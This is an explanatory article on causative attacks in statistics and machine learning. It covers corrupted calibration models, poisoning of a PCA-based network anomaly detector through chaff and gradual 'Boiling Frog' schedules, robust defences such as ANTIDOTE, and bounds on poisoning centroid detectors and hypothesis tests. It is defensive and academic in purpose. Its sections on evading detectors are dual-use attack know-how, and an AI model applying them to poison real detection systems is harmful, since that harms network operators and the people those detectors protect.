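# Causative attacks on statistical inference: corrupting the assumed model rather than the sampled data

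## What an estimator assumes and how an attacker can corrupt it

Statistical estimation infers a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as the pressure inside a pipe or the share of voters who favour a candidate, from data that depend on it imperfectly. Every method of estimation needs both the data and a model of how such data arise. Most work on manipulation concerns the data, such as false readings, invented survey answers or altered entries. In a causative attack, the attacker corrupts the model by interfering with the process by which the analyst learns how the data behave, and the analyst then draws wrong conclusions from unaltered data.

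### Samples, models and estimators

Take a pressure sensor on a pipe. The unknown quantity, written X, is the pressure. The readings now under analysis are the *sample*. A reading is not the pressure itself, because the sensor multiplies the pressure by a fixed factor, its *gain*, and random noise then pushes the result up or down:

reading = gain × X + noise

The noise here follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of readings fall within one unit of their centre. An *estimator* is a rule that turns the sample into a guess at X. The obvious estimator averages the readings and divides the result by the gain.

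That division requires a value for the gain, which the sample does not contain. The gain is part of the *assumed model*, the probability distributions that the analyst assumes for the unknown quantity X and the sample. Bayesian statistics, which treats uncertainty about X as a probability distribution, splits this model into two parts. The *prior* is the distribution of X before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood* is the distribution of the data for each possible value of X, and for the sensor it includes the gain and the size of the noise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution of X after the data. An analyst who wants a single number can report the posterior's average.

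Changing the assumed model can reverse an estimate even when the data stay the same. Suppose the pressure X can only be 8 or 10, the prior gives each an even chance, and the single reading is 8.5. If the assumed gain is 1, readings should centre on 8 or 10, and the posterior probability that X is 8 is 73%. If the assumed gain is 0.8, with the same reading and prior, readings should centre on 6.4 or 8, and the posterior probability that X is 10 is 89%. Altering the prior can also reverse the estimate. With a gain of 1 and a prior probability of 90% that X is 10, the posterior probability that X is 10 is 77%.

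Many estimators don't use a prior. Maximum likelihood, the most common of them, still needs the likelihood, which it uses to find the value of X that makes the observed sample most probable. For this sensor, that value is again the average reading divided by the gain.

The figures in an assumed model usually come from historical records or an expert. *Historical records* are earlier data to which the analyst fits the model; machine-learning researchers call them training data. For the sensor, a technician applied known pressures, wrote down the readings, and worked out the gain from these calibration records. An *expert* is a person, group or system whose judgement supplies all or part of the model. The manufacturer may state the gain, and an engineer may say which pressures are plausible. Network security has used both sources. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues,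 2006) describes how designers of intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for break-ins, traditionally had an expert write rules for normal and hostile behaviour, and how later designers trained the systems on examples of each.

### The attack and its name

Sihag and Tajer (2020), in *Secure Estimation Under Causative Attacks*, describe the threat for estimation in general. The analyst assumes a distribution π for X and a distribution f(· | X) for each observation, and builds the estimator from them. An attacker who corrupts only the data leaves the estimator sound, because it was designed from a correct model, and the usual remedy is to remove the bad observations. Corrupting the model makes decisions unreliable even when the data are clean. An attacker can do this by contaminating the historical records or by confusing or compromising the expert.

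Such an attacker needs the assumed model to be far enough from the truth to do damage, yet close enough that the discrepancy does not reveal the attack. To counter this, Sihag and Tajer propose a set of rules for jointly estimating X and deciding which model is true.

The word "causative" is older than their work and comes from machine-learning security. Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems by three properties, one of which was the attacker's influence. They defined causative attacks as those that "alter the training process through influence over the training data". In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes or studies the finished system to find inputs it gets wrong. The other two properties are how specific the attacker's target is and whether the attacker wants to get harmful items through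 or cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), by an overlapping group of researchers, later recast the scheme as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data, which are the new cases the trained system makes predictions about. An exploratory attacker corrupts only the evaluation data, while a causative attacker corrupts the training data and may also corrupt the evaluation data.

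Tampering with training data is now commonly called *poisoning*. The attacker adds, alters, copies or deletes records so that the model fitted to them changes as the attacker wishes. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* keeps the Berkeley division and explains "causative" as manipulation of training data. Researchers have studied poisoning mostly in classifiers. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) describes work on poisoning Bayesian analysis as being at an earlier stage, although traditional Bayesian inference assumes that no one has tampered with the data.

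The spam filter SpamBayes, for example, scores each word by how often it has appeared in a user's past spam and past legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) describes an attack in which the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The user marks them as spam, and the filter retrains and treats every word in the dictionary as a stronger sign of spam. Legitimate mail that the attacker never saw then lands in the spam folder. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

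The Berkeley definition covers only attacks on training data, and Sihag and Tajer extended it to attacks on the expert. The extension matters because Barreno and colleagues had treated expert knowledge as a defense. They argued that a prior can encode what an expert knows, and that a learner with more prior information depends less on fitting the data exactly, which gives an attacker less influence. This argument holds when the prior is uncorrupted. If the attacker can influence the expert, a strong prior makes the damage worse because it reduces the weight given to the data.

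### One sensor under two attacks

The true pressure is 10. In the first scenario, the gain is 1 and the analyst knows it, but an attacker replaces 5% of the readings with the value 100. This is *sample contamination*: part of the sample is corrupt, but the assumed model is still correct for the rest. With a large sample, the average reading is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, an error of nearly half the true value. The median rises only to about 10.07, because half of all readings must lie below it, and that half makes up 52.6% of the uncorrupted readings. If the attacker used a million instead of 100, the average would rise above 50,000 and the median would still be about 10.07.

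Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), gave this situation its standard mathematical form, *Huber's contamination model*. The observations follow the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the assumed normal distribution, H is an unknown contaminating distribution, and ε, the corrupted fraction, is a number that the analyst knows. In the sensor example ε is 0.05 and H puts all its weight on 100. Huber was thinking of gross errors, such as slips in recording, more than of enemies, and he pointed out that seemingly mild departures from normality can ruin the sample average. His remedy was a compromise that treats small deviations as the average does and large ones as the median does. Later writers gave the adversary more freedom. In the strong contamination model that *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) adopts, the attacker inspects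 the sample before deciding what to do and can replace good observations, whereas Huber's adversary can only add bad ones.

The *breakdown point* measures how much of this corruption an estimator can withstand. Hampel (1971) defined the concept for sequences of estimators in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, and Donoho and Huber defined a finite-sample version in 1983. *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) gives their version as the minimum fraction of contaminated observations that can completely distort the result, which for the sensor means pushing the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single wild reading can do this to an average, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median of 101 readings stays within the range of the uncorrupted readings even if an attacker makes 50 of them arbitrarily large, but an attacker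 who corrupts 51 can move it arbitrarily far.

MIT's lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted data that an estimator survives, rather than the smallest that defeats it. The two definitions differ by one observation. The notes also prove that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding 3 to every reading adds 3 to the estimate. This is because if half the readings cluster around 0 and the other half around 1,000, nothing in the sample shows which cluster is genuine.

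In the second scenario, the sensor's true gain is 0.8, so a pressure of 10 produces readings centred on 8. Unaltered calibration records would show readings near 8 at an applied pressure of 10 and near 4 at a pressure of 5. An attacker who can edit the log adds one-fifth of the applied pressure to each entry. The entries now centre on 10 and 5, with their natural noise intact, and the analyst who fits the model to them concludes that the gain is 1. Nobody tampers with the sample collected afterwards. Its mean and median are both 8, and dividing either by a gain of 1 gives an estimated pressure of 8 when the true pressure is 10.

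| True pressure 10 | Assumed gain | True gain | Readings | Average gives | Median gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | clean | 10 | 10 |
| Sample contamination | 1 | 1 | 5% replaced by 100 | 14.5 | 10.07 |
| Model corruption | 1 | 0.8 | clean | 8 | 8 |

Trimming the extreme readings or using Huber's compromise would also give 8, because the sample contains no outliers. The median's high breakdown point does not limit the harm either, because it concerns corrupted observations in the sample, and here there are none. If the attacker's edits had put the gain at 0.01, the median would have given a pressure of 800.

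### Convergence to the wrong value

When the assumed model is corrupted, collecting more data, the usual remedy for an uncertain estimate, makes the analyst more confident in a wrong one. After 100 readings, the analyst reports a pressure of 8 with a margin of error of about 0.2. After 10,000, the estimate is even closer to 8 and the margin is about 0.02.

Sample contamination also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that under Huber's model with a constant ε, no estimator can be consistent, meaning that none can converge on the truth as the sample grows. In the first scenario, the median stays at 10.07 however large the sample becomes. But the attacker cannot make that error much larger without corrupting more of the readings, and it shrinks as ε shrinks. The error of 2 in the second scenario does not depend on the state of the sample.

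The general theory of such limits goes back to the econometrician Halbert White. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, an article in *Econometrica* (1982), White showed that a maximum-likelihood estimator built on a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the true value. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) identify the limit. It is the parameter value whose distribution lies closest to the actual distribution of the data, where closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over data as they really occur, of the logarithm of the actual probability density divided by the assumed one. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and with centres μ₀ and μ₁, the divergence is

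(μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2σ²

The readings centre on 8, but the corrupted model centres them on X. The divergence is therefore (8 − X)²/2, which has its minimum of zero at X = 8.

That zero makes the attack hard to detect. Most misspecified models fit imperfectly even at their best-fitting parameter values, and an analyst can look for signs of the misfit. White derived several tests for such signs from a property of correct models, which is that the variance of the score (the slope of the log-likelihood) equals the average curvature of the log-likelihood. A gap between the two indicates that the model is wrong. For the sensor with an assumed gain of 1, the score is the reading minus X, which has a variance of 1, and the curvature is also 1, so the doctored model passes the test.

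No test on the same readings can distinguish a gain of 1 with a pressure of 8 from a gain of 0.8 with a pressure of 10. Both pairs imply the same distribution of readings, normal with centre 8 and standard deviation 1, so any sample is equally probable under both. Gain and pressure affect the readings only through their product, and infinitely many pairs have the product 8. Statisticians say that gain and pressure are not separately *identifiable* from such data.

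A careless attacker might still be detected. Multiplying every entry in the calibration log by 1.25 would also turn a gain of 0.8 into 1, but it would inflate the noise by the same factor. The analyst would expect live readings with a standard deviation of 1.25, so a hundred or so readings with a standard deviation of 1 would look suspicious. The attacker can avoid this by adding the right amount to each entry, which changes the gain without inflating the noise.

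To expose the careful version, the analyst needs information that the readings do not contain. A second sensor with a correct calibration would put the pressure at 10. With 100 readings from each sensor, chance alone would rarely separate the two estimates by more than 0.3, so a gap of 2 could not be an accident. The gap would not show which sensor had the corrupt model, unless the analyst had reason to trust one of them. Sihag and Tajer describe an earlier design for this arrangement, in which one of two sensors is secure and the estimator drops the other whenever a test finds it under attack. A second sensor of the same make, with its gain taken from the same doctored log, would also put the pressure at 8 and falsely reassure the analyst.

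Outside knowledge of X can do the same job. If a valve is known to hold the pressure between 9.5 and 10.5, an estimate of 8 signals that something is wrong. A Bayesian prior can express this knowledge, but including it in the calculation is a weak safeguard. With a prior centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred readings around 8 give a posterior average of 8.02. The data overwhelm the prior, and the analyst won't notice the conflict without comparing the two. The analyst could also change X by a known amount. If the pressure is raised by 5 units and the readings rise by 4, the analyst has a fresh calibration that the attacker has had no chance to edit.

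### Where the two threats overlap

Corrupting the data and corrupting the model are less distinct than the sensor example suggests, because both attacks create a mismatch between the distribution the analyst assumes and the one the data follow. Huang and colleagues treat this mismatch as central to their subject. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that training and evaluation data come from the same distribution, and an attacker with some control over either set can break that assumption.

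Sihag and Tajer's mathematics is the same whether someone falsified the model or altered the observations, because in both cases the analyst assumes f and the data follow some other distribution. They therefore compare their setting with Byzantine attacks on sensor networks, in which captured sensors transmit whatever the attacker likes. In the pressure sensor example, if the attacker leaves the gain at its correct value of 1 and subtracts 2 from every live reading, the analyst receives the same numbers as before and reports the same wrong pressure of 8. Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, study this sort of adversary, who sees the whole sample and may shift every point in it, subject to a cap on the average size of the shifts. The median does no better than the average against a uniform shift. It succeeded in the first scenario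 because 95% of the readings still followed the assumed model.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* points out that the strong contamination model also covers misspecification, provided that the actual distribution lies within a small total variation distance of the assumed one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals the fraction of observations that an adversary would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two normal distributions centred on 10 and 8, both with unit standard deviation, is 0.68. The doctored gain is therefore equivalent to corrupting 68% of the readings, well above the limit of one half. Had the true gain been 0.99, the distance would have been about 0.04, a level of contamination that the median handles easily,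 and the error in the estimate would have been only 0.1. A slight corruption of the model is thus much like a slight corruption of the sample, but the two differ when the model is wrong for most of the data.

Poisoned calibration records are also a contaminated sample, taken one stage before the live readings. Suppose the technician took many calibration readings at a pressure of 10, all centred on 8, and the attacker can replace only 5% of them. Setting those to 48 moves the average to 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 48 = 10, so an analyst who fits the gain by averaging gets 1, as in the second scenario. An analyst who uses the median gets 8.07, which gives a gain of 0.807 and a later pressure estimate of 9.92. The median didn't help with the live readings, but it nearly cancels the attack when applied to the calibration records. Huang and colleagues recommend robust statistics for training data on the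 assumption that most records come from a well-behaved source and the rest are hostile. The remaining error depends on the estimator and the fraction of records corrupted, and if the attacker has rewritten the whole log, there are no uncorrupted readings from which to recover the gain.

The kind of caution that makes sense also depends on when the analyst steps in. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contamination that happens before a decision from a change in the environment that comes after it. If the contamination has already happened, the statistician can be somewhat optimistic, searching near the corrupted data for a plausible clean distribution and fitting to that. If the change is still to come, the statistician prepares for the worst distribution within some range. An analyst who still has the calibration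 log can try to repair it. One who has inherited only the figure "gain = 1" has nothing to repair, and can only hedge across the gains that seem possible or look for a second source. Much expert advice is also a single number with no records behind it, so there is no majority of sound data to correct it.

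## A network traffic detector trained on poisoned records

An attacker can corrupt historical records without breaking into where they are stored. Some systems build their models from activity they observe, and anyone who takes part in that activity supplies some of the records. One such system looks for unusual traffic on backbone networks, the long-distance networks that carry data between cities. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could make this detector miss an attack by sending extra traffic through the network a week in advance.

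### How the detector works

A backbone network consists of links between nodes, called points of presence, where customers' traffic enters and leaves. A *flow* is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another, and it may cross several links. Operators want to know when a flow surges, as happens in a denial-of-service attack, where the attacker floods a victim with traffic. But measuring every flow takes a lot of resources, and routers routinely report only the total volume on each link, which combines many flows. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) gives examples in which a sharp spike in one flow was barely visible on some of the links that carried it.

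Lakhina and colleagues solved the problem by examining all the links at once. Traffic volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a network with 40 links doesn't vary in 40 independent ways. They studied the European backbone of the American company Sprint and Abilene, a network that mainly served American universities. Three or four patterns accounted for the vast majority of the variation across more than 40 links on each network.

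The method that finds these patterns is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It treats each measurement of the network as a point in a space with one dimension per link, and subtracts the average so that the points centre on zero. It then finds the direction in which the points vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For Abilene, the first four components define the *normal subspace*. If y is a new measurement, m is the average of past measurements, and V is the matrix whose columns are the four directions, then

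residual = (I − VVᵀ)(y − m)

where I is the identity matrix. The term VVᵀ(y − m) is the part of the deviation that the four patterns explain, and the residual is the rest. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. Lakhina and colleagues set the threshold with a formula called the Q-statistic, which implicitly assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution. Past traffic supplies the historical records here, and the current measurement is the sample. The assumed model consists of the average, the normal subspace and the threshold.

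### Tilting the subspace

PCA's directions depend only on the variance of the data, so an attacker who makes one flow more variable during training pulls the normal subspace towards that flow. A later surge in the same flow then leaves a smaller residual.

Suppose two links each carry 100 units of traffic on average. A shared daily rhythm moves both up and down together with a standard deviation of 10, and each link has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1. Plotted against each other, the measurements form a long, thin cloud at 45 degrees, and a detector with one component treats variation along the cloud's long axis as normal. Distances from that axis have a standard deviation of 1, so an operator might set the alarm to go off at a distance of 3. A denial-of-service attack that adds 30 units to link 2 moves the measurement about 21 units from the axis and sets off the alarm.

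Now suppose the attacker spends the training week sending extra traffic, known as *chaff*, over link 2. In each interval the attacker tosses a coin and sends either 20 units or nothing. This raises the link's average traffic by 10% and stretches the cloud in the direction of link 2. The operator retrains the detector on that week's traffic, again setting the alarm at three standard deviations. The attacker then stops sending chaff and launches the attack.

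| | Clean training week | Poisoned training week |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the normal axis | 45° | 58° |
| Expected traffic on link 2 | 100 | 110 |
| Alarm threshold | 3 | 18.8 |
| Distance of the attack from the axis | 21.2 | 10.5 |
| Result | alarm | no alarm |

The tilt of the axis halves the distance only when combined with the higher average, which makes an attack of 30 units look like a surge of 20. The resulting distance of 10.5 would still have set off the original alarm. The attack succeeds because the chaff also scattered the training measurements around the new axis, so the operator's rule set the threshold six times as high.

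Every record in the poisoned week is accurate, because the chaff crossed the link and the routers counted it correctly, so checking the log for false entries would not reveal the poisoning. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, assumes that the attacker cannot delay or discard other people's traffic, and that the attacker does not falsify the routers' reports because inconsistencies with neighbouring nodes' reports could expose the compromised router.

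### The Abilene experiments

The Berkeley and Intel team tested the attack on real Abilene traffic, first in the 2008 paper and then more fully in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). The data covered March to September 2004, when the network had 12 points of presence and 144 flows, and included 2,016 five-minute measurements per week. For the main experiments in 2009, they trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next, choosing the two weeks in which a detector trained on clean data missed the fewest attacks. They simulated a denial-of-service attack on every flow in every five-minute interval of the test week and counted how many the detector missed.

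The clean detector missed about 4% of the attacks. Nelson found that for 99% of flows, each unit of attack traffic typically added at least one unit to the residual. The exceptions were two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the normal subspace that an attacker could exploit them without poisoning the detector. An attacker targeting any other flow had a reason to poison the detector first.

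The team compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random, as in the two-link example. A locally informed attacker can see the current traffic x on the link where the chaff enters, and adds chaff only when x exceeds some level a, usually the average:

chaff = (max(0, x − a))^θ

Here θ controls the intensity. The researchers called this scheme Add-More-If-Bigger. It adds chaff to existing traffic peaks, so it produces more variance than the same amount sent at random times.

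A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker is likely to have these powers, but the team included the case to find out how much damage this kind of poisoning could do. They could solve the attacker's optimisation problem only approximately, and their solution put all the chaff on the links of the target flow. The locally informed attacker, who can reach only that flow, therefore already puts the chaff in the right place and lacks only the information to time it perfectly.

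In the 2008 experiments, Add-More-If-Bigger raised the rate of missed attacks from 4% to about 8% by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links. With 10% added traffic, the detector missed 24% of attacks. In the 2009 experiments, it missed 28% under the same scheme with 10% added traffic, and 38% when the attacker was globally informed. With about 30% added traffic, the globally informed attacker could evade detection more than 90% of the time, although Rubinstein and colleagues thought that so much chaff would probably reveal the poisoning. The percentages of added traffic refer to the links along one flow, so the increase in the network's total traffic was smaller.

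At a 28% success rate, most attacks fail, but the attacker can try again five minutes later. The operator cannot solve the problem by choosing a better threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, and the team measured this trade-off across all possible thresholds. Under Add-More-If-Bigger with 20% added traffic, the detector did little better than chance. Rubinstein and colleagues had already found in 2008 that using more principal components did not help either.

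### Poisoning over several weeks

Network traffic changes over time, so operators have to retrain the detector regularly. The researchers assumed that operators retrain it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing any measurements it had flagged. This filtering offers some protection against a sudden burst of chaff, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to corrupt.

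A patient attacker can begin with too little chaff to be detected. The next week's model treats that amount as normal and will accept slightly more, so the attacker increases the amount. The team named this strategy *Boiling Frog*, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough.

The researchers tested four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of attacks with 5% weekly growth and more than 70% with 15%. An attacker with only one week would have needed to increase traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss 50% of attacks. The filter rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week in the three slower schedules. It rejected much more in the 15% schedule at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month.

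These results come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker, so Rubinstein and colleagues fitted a simulation to one real week and generated a series of similar weeks from it. They argue that this makes the result stronger, because steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector. In real traffic, innocent changes are hard to distinguish from slow poisoning. That is a fair argument about vulnerability, but the exact evasion rates might be quite different on a real network, where the detector's ordinary errors would also be larger.

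### ANTIDOTE

The team's defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures spread. Variance gives great weight to extreme values because it squares each distance from the average. ANTIDOTE instead uses the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. Changing the last value to 200 raises the standard deviation to about 90 but leaves the MAD at 1. Like the median, the MAD has a breakdown point of one half.

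The new detector first centres the measurements on their spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, then searches for the direction in which they have the largest MAD. Standard PCA can calculate its directions exactly, but no efficient method exists for calculating the direction of largest MAD exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses a search algorithm called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The algorithm takes the best direction found so far and tries a grid of angles between it and the axis of each link in turn. It keeps any improvement, then repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After finding a direction, it removes the variation in that direction from the data and searches for the next one.

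ANTIDOTE also replaces the Q-statistic, which assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution. In the Abilene data, extreme residuals were more common than this assumption predicts. When combined with the robust subspace, the Q-statistic gave a threshold that was far too low and would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, to the squared residuals. It estimates the distribution's centre with the median and its width with the MAD, so a few extreme training measurements have little effect on the threshold. An attacker would find this threshold harder to inflate than the one in the two-link example.

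Nelson reports that, for any given amount of chaff, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as the original detector. At 10% added traffic, that would reduce the locally informed attacker's success from 28% to about 14%, which is still nearly four times the clean detector's miss rate. Nelson calls the increase in missed attacks and false alarms on clean data "insignificant". When the training data contained chaff, ANTIDOTE also protected nearly all flows better than the original detector did.

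The MAD's high breakdown point rules out only unlimited distortion, and a smaller distortion may be enough to hide an attack. Add-More-If-Bigger also alters many measurements, since it adds chaff whenever traffic is above average. If that happens in close to half of all intervals, the corrupted fraction is near the MAD's breakdown point.

### Limits on moving a centroid

A defence that survives the attacks its designers tried in experiments may still fail against a cleverer one. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) looked for mathematical limits on what any attacker could achieve. They studied a simpler detector, which averages its training points to find a centre, or *centroid*, and flags any new point more than a fixed distance r from it. The detector updates the centre as new points arrive, ignoring those it flags.

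An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point must drag the centre towards it. The best way to do so is to submit points at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by D, the distance the centre has moved divided by r. If the detector started with n training points and keeps all its data, then after i attack points

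D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm means that large shifts take many attack points, because each new point has less influence on a growing average. But a detector that keeps every point adapts slowly to real changes in traffic. If it instead keeps a fixed number of points, with each new point replacing an average one, the attacker can achieve D = i/n. With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps every point, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed number.

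Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice honest traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction ε of the new points. Each attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest point moves it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ε = (1 − ε)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

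ε / (1 − ε)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. This limits what a slow attack such as Boiling Frog can gain against a centroid detector when the attacker controls little of the data.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. If the centre moves far enough, some honest points will fall outside the accepted region, and the detector will ignore them just when it needs them to correct the shift. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms. When the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the operator stops the updates and returns to an earlier, safe centre. Provided that honest data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected shift is then at most

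(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

For ε = 5% and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested these limits on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 kinds of real attack as targets. The theory predicted that an attacker would need to control 5.5% of the traffic for the easiest target and 15.2% for the hardest. Simulations of these two cases agreed closely with the predictions. Poisoning failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6% for the easiest target, and failed at 14% and succeeded at 16% for the hardest.

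The protection this offers depends on the site. Supplying 10% of the requests to a popular website would take substantial resources, but on a quiet one it might take very little effort. Such modest shares of traffic were also enough because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. An operator using the false-alarm limit also needs a reliable way to tell which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence.

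The fixed radius matters too. Kloft and Laskov note that an attacker could also poison a radius learned from the data. The subspace detector has this weakness because it sets a new threshold each time it is retrained, and Kloft and Laskov's bounds do not apply to it.

### What carries over to newer systems

The centroid bounds are theorems, so they still apply to any detector that meets their assumptions. The Abilene percentages were measured on one university network in 2004 and can't be expected to match those on a modern commercial network. But any detector that retrains on unverified activity gives outsiders some influence over what it treats as normal.

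*Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids* studies the same problem in networks of electricity meters, and reports no suitable existing defence against poisoning there. It examines how the choice of regression method, loss function and threshold affects the damage, and also uses robust statistics as a defence.

In a doctoral thesis, Paracha (2026) developed SecureLearn, which combines defences by cleaning the training data and training the model on deliberately altered examples. It kept accuracy above 90% against three kinds of poisoning in random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes models and neural networks. These were all classifiers trained on labelled examples. A traffic detector has no labels to check its records against, so these results are only weak evidence that the same approach would protect a detector.

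## A hypothesis test whose reference data are partly fake

Kloft and Laskov's limits apply to one kind of detector, and a defender who knows about the attack could switch to another. But with enough fake records, an attacker can defeat every detector. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, worked out how many it takes for the basic statistical problem of deciding whether a sequence of data came from a particular source. An image analyst faces this problem when asked whether a certain camera took a photograph. The analyst compares the photograph with others known to come from that camera, and an attacker who adds fakes to this reference set changes what the analyst expects the camera to produce.

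### The game

Source X produces symbols from a finite set, such as heads and tails. Each symbol is an independent draw from the same distribution P, which makes the source *memoryless*. The defender doesn't know P but has a reference sequence from X, and must decide whether a new test sequence also came from X. Rejecting a sequence that did come from X is a false alarm. Accepting a sequence from another source Y, with distribution Q, is a missed detection.

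The attacker first adds fake records to the reference data and shuffles the result, so a record's position doesn't reveal whether it is fake. Fakes make up a fraction ε of the final reference data. The defender knows ε but not which records are fake. If the test sequence comes from Y, the attacker may also alter it, as long as the average change per symbol is at most L. In Barni and Tondi's earlier version of the game, *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), the attacker could alter only the test sequence.

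A strategy for the defender is a rule for which pairs of test and reference sequences to accept. The rule can use only *first-order statistics*, meaning how often each symbol occurs in each sequence. Its false-alarm probability must be at most 2^(−λn), where n is the length of the test sequence and the positive number λ sets how strict the requirement is. This bound must hold for every possible P and every choice of fakes, because the attacker corrupts the reference data even when the test sequence is genuine.

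The attacker's strategy specifies which fakes to use, given the genuine reference data, and how to alter the test sequence. The payoff is the probability of a missed detection. The attacker tries to raise it and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

### The defender's best test

Suppose first that the reference data are clean. Let V be the symbol frequencies in the test sequence, R the frequencies in the k reference records, and U the frequencies in both sequences combined. The defender calculates

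h(V, R) = D(V‖U) + (k/n) D(R‖U)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the two sets of frequencies agree, and it grows as they move apart.

If the reference data have frequencies T and a fraction ε of them are fake, the defender considers every set of frequencies A that the fakes might have. Removing those fakes would leave

(T − εA) / (1 − ε)

The defender calculates h for each possible remainder and accepts the test sequence if the smallest value is below λ minus a correction that shrinks to zero as the sequences get longer. So the defender accepts if deleting some set of records of the right size would make the reference data match the test sequence.

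The defender must be this lenient to meet the false-alarm requirement, because any of the remainders might be the genuine data. Barni and Tondi prove that every rule meeting the requirement accepts everything this one accepts. Therefore, no such rule can have fewer missed detections, whatever the attacker does and whatever Y is. Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*.

The solution of this game is stronger than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game may have several Nash equilibria, and nothing guarantees that the players will reach one. Here the defender has one best rule, and the attacker's best reply is to choose the fakes and alterations that minimize h. This is the only *rationalizable* equilibrium, the only pair of strategies left once the players discard those that are worse whatever the opponent does. If several sets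 of fakes work equally well, the attacker can use any of them without changing the outcome.

The proof of uniqueness applies to long sequences and to an attacker who sees the sequence from Y before choosing the fakes. The advantage of seeing it disappears as the sequences grow, because the frequencies in the sequence from Y approach Q. An attacker who knows only Q can then defeat the defender for the same set of sources.

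### How many fakes defeat every test

The attacker wins if the same corrupted reference data could have come from either source. Suppose the genuine records follow P and the fakes have frequencies A, or the genuine records follow Q and the fakes have frequencies B. The two cases look the same if

(1 − ε)P + εA = (1 − ε)Q + εB

which rearranges to

A − B = ((1 − ε)/ε) (Q − P)

Let d be the total variation distance between P and Q, which equals the sum of the positive entries of Q − P. The positive entries of A − B cannot add up to more than 1, because the probabilities in A add up to 1. Suitable fakes therefore exist if (1 − ε)d/ε is at most 1, and only then. This gives the limit:

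d ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

When the test sequence comes from Q, the defender should reject it if the genuine reference records came from P and accept it if they came from Q. But the defender's data look the same in both cases, so any rule accepts equally often in both. A rule that rejects 95% of the time, for example, has a false-alarm probability of 95% and misses 5% of the sequences it should reject. The two error probabilities add up to 1 however long the sequences are. Using the order of the symbols would not help, so the limit doesn't depend on the restriction to first-order statistics.

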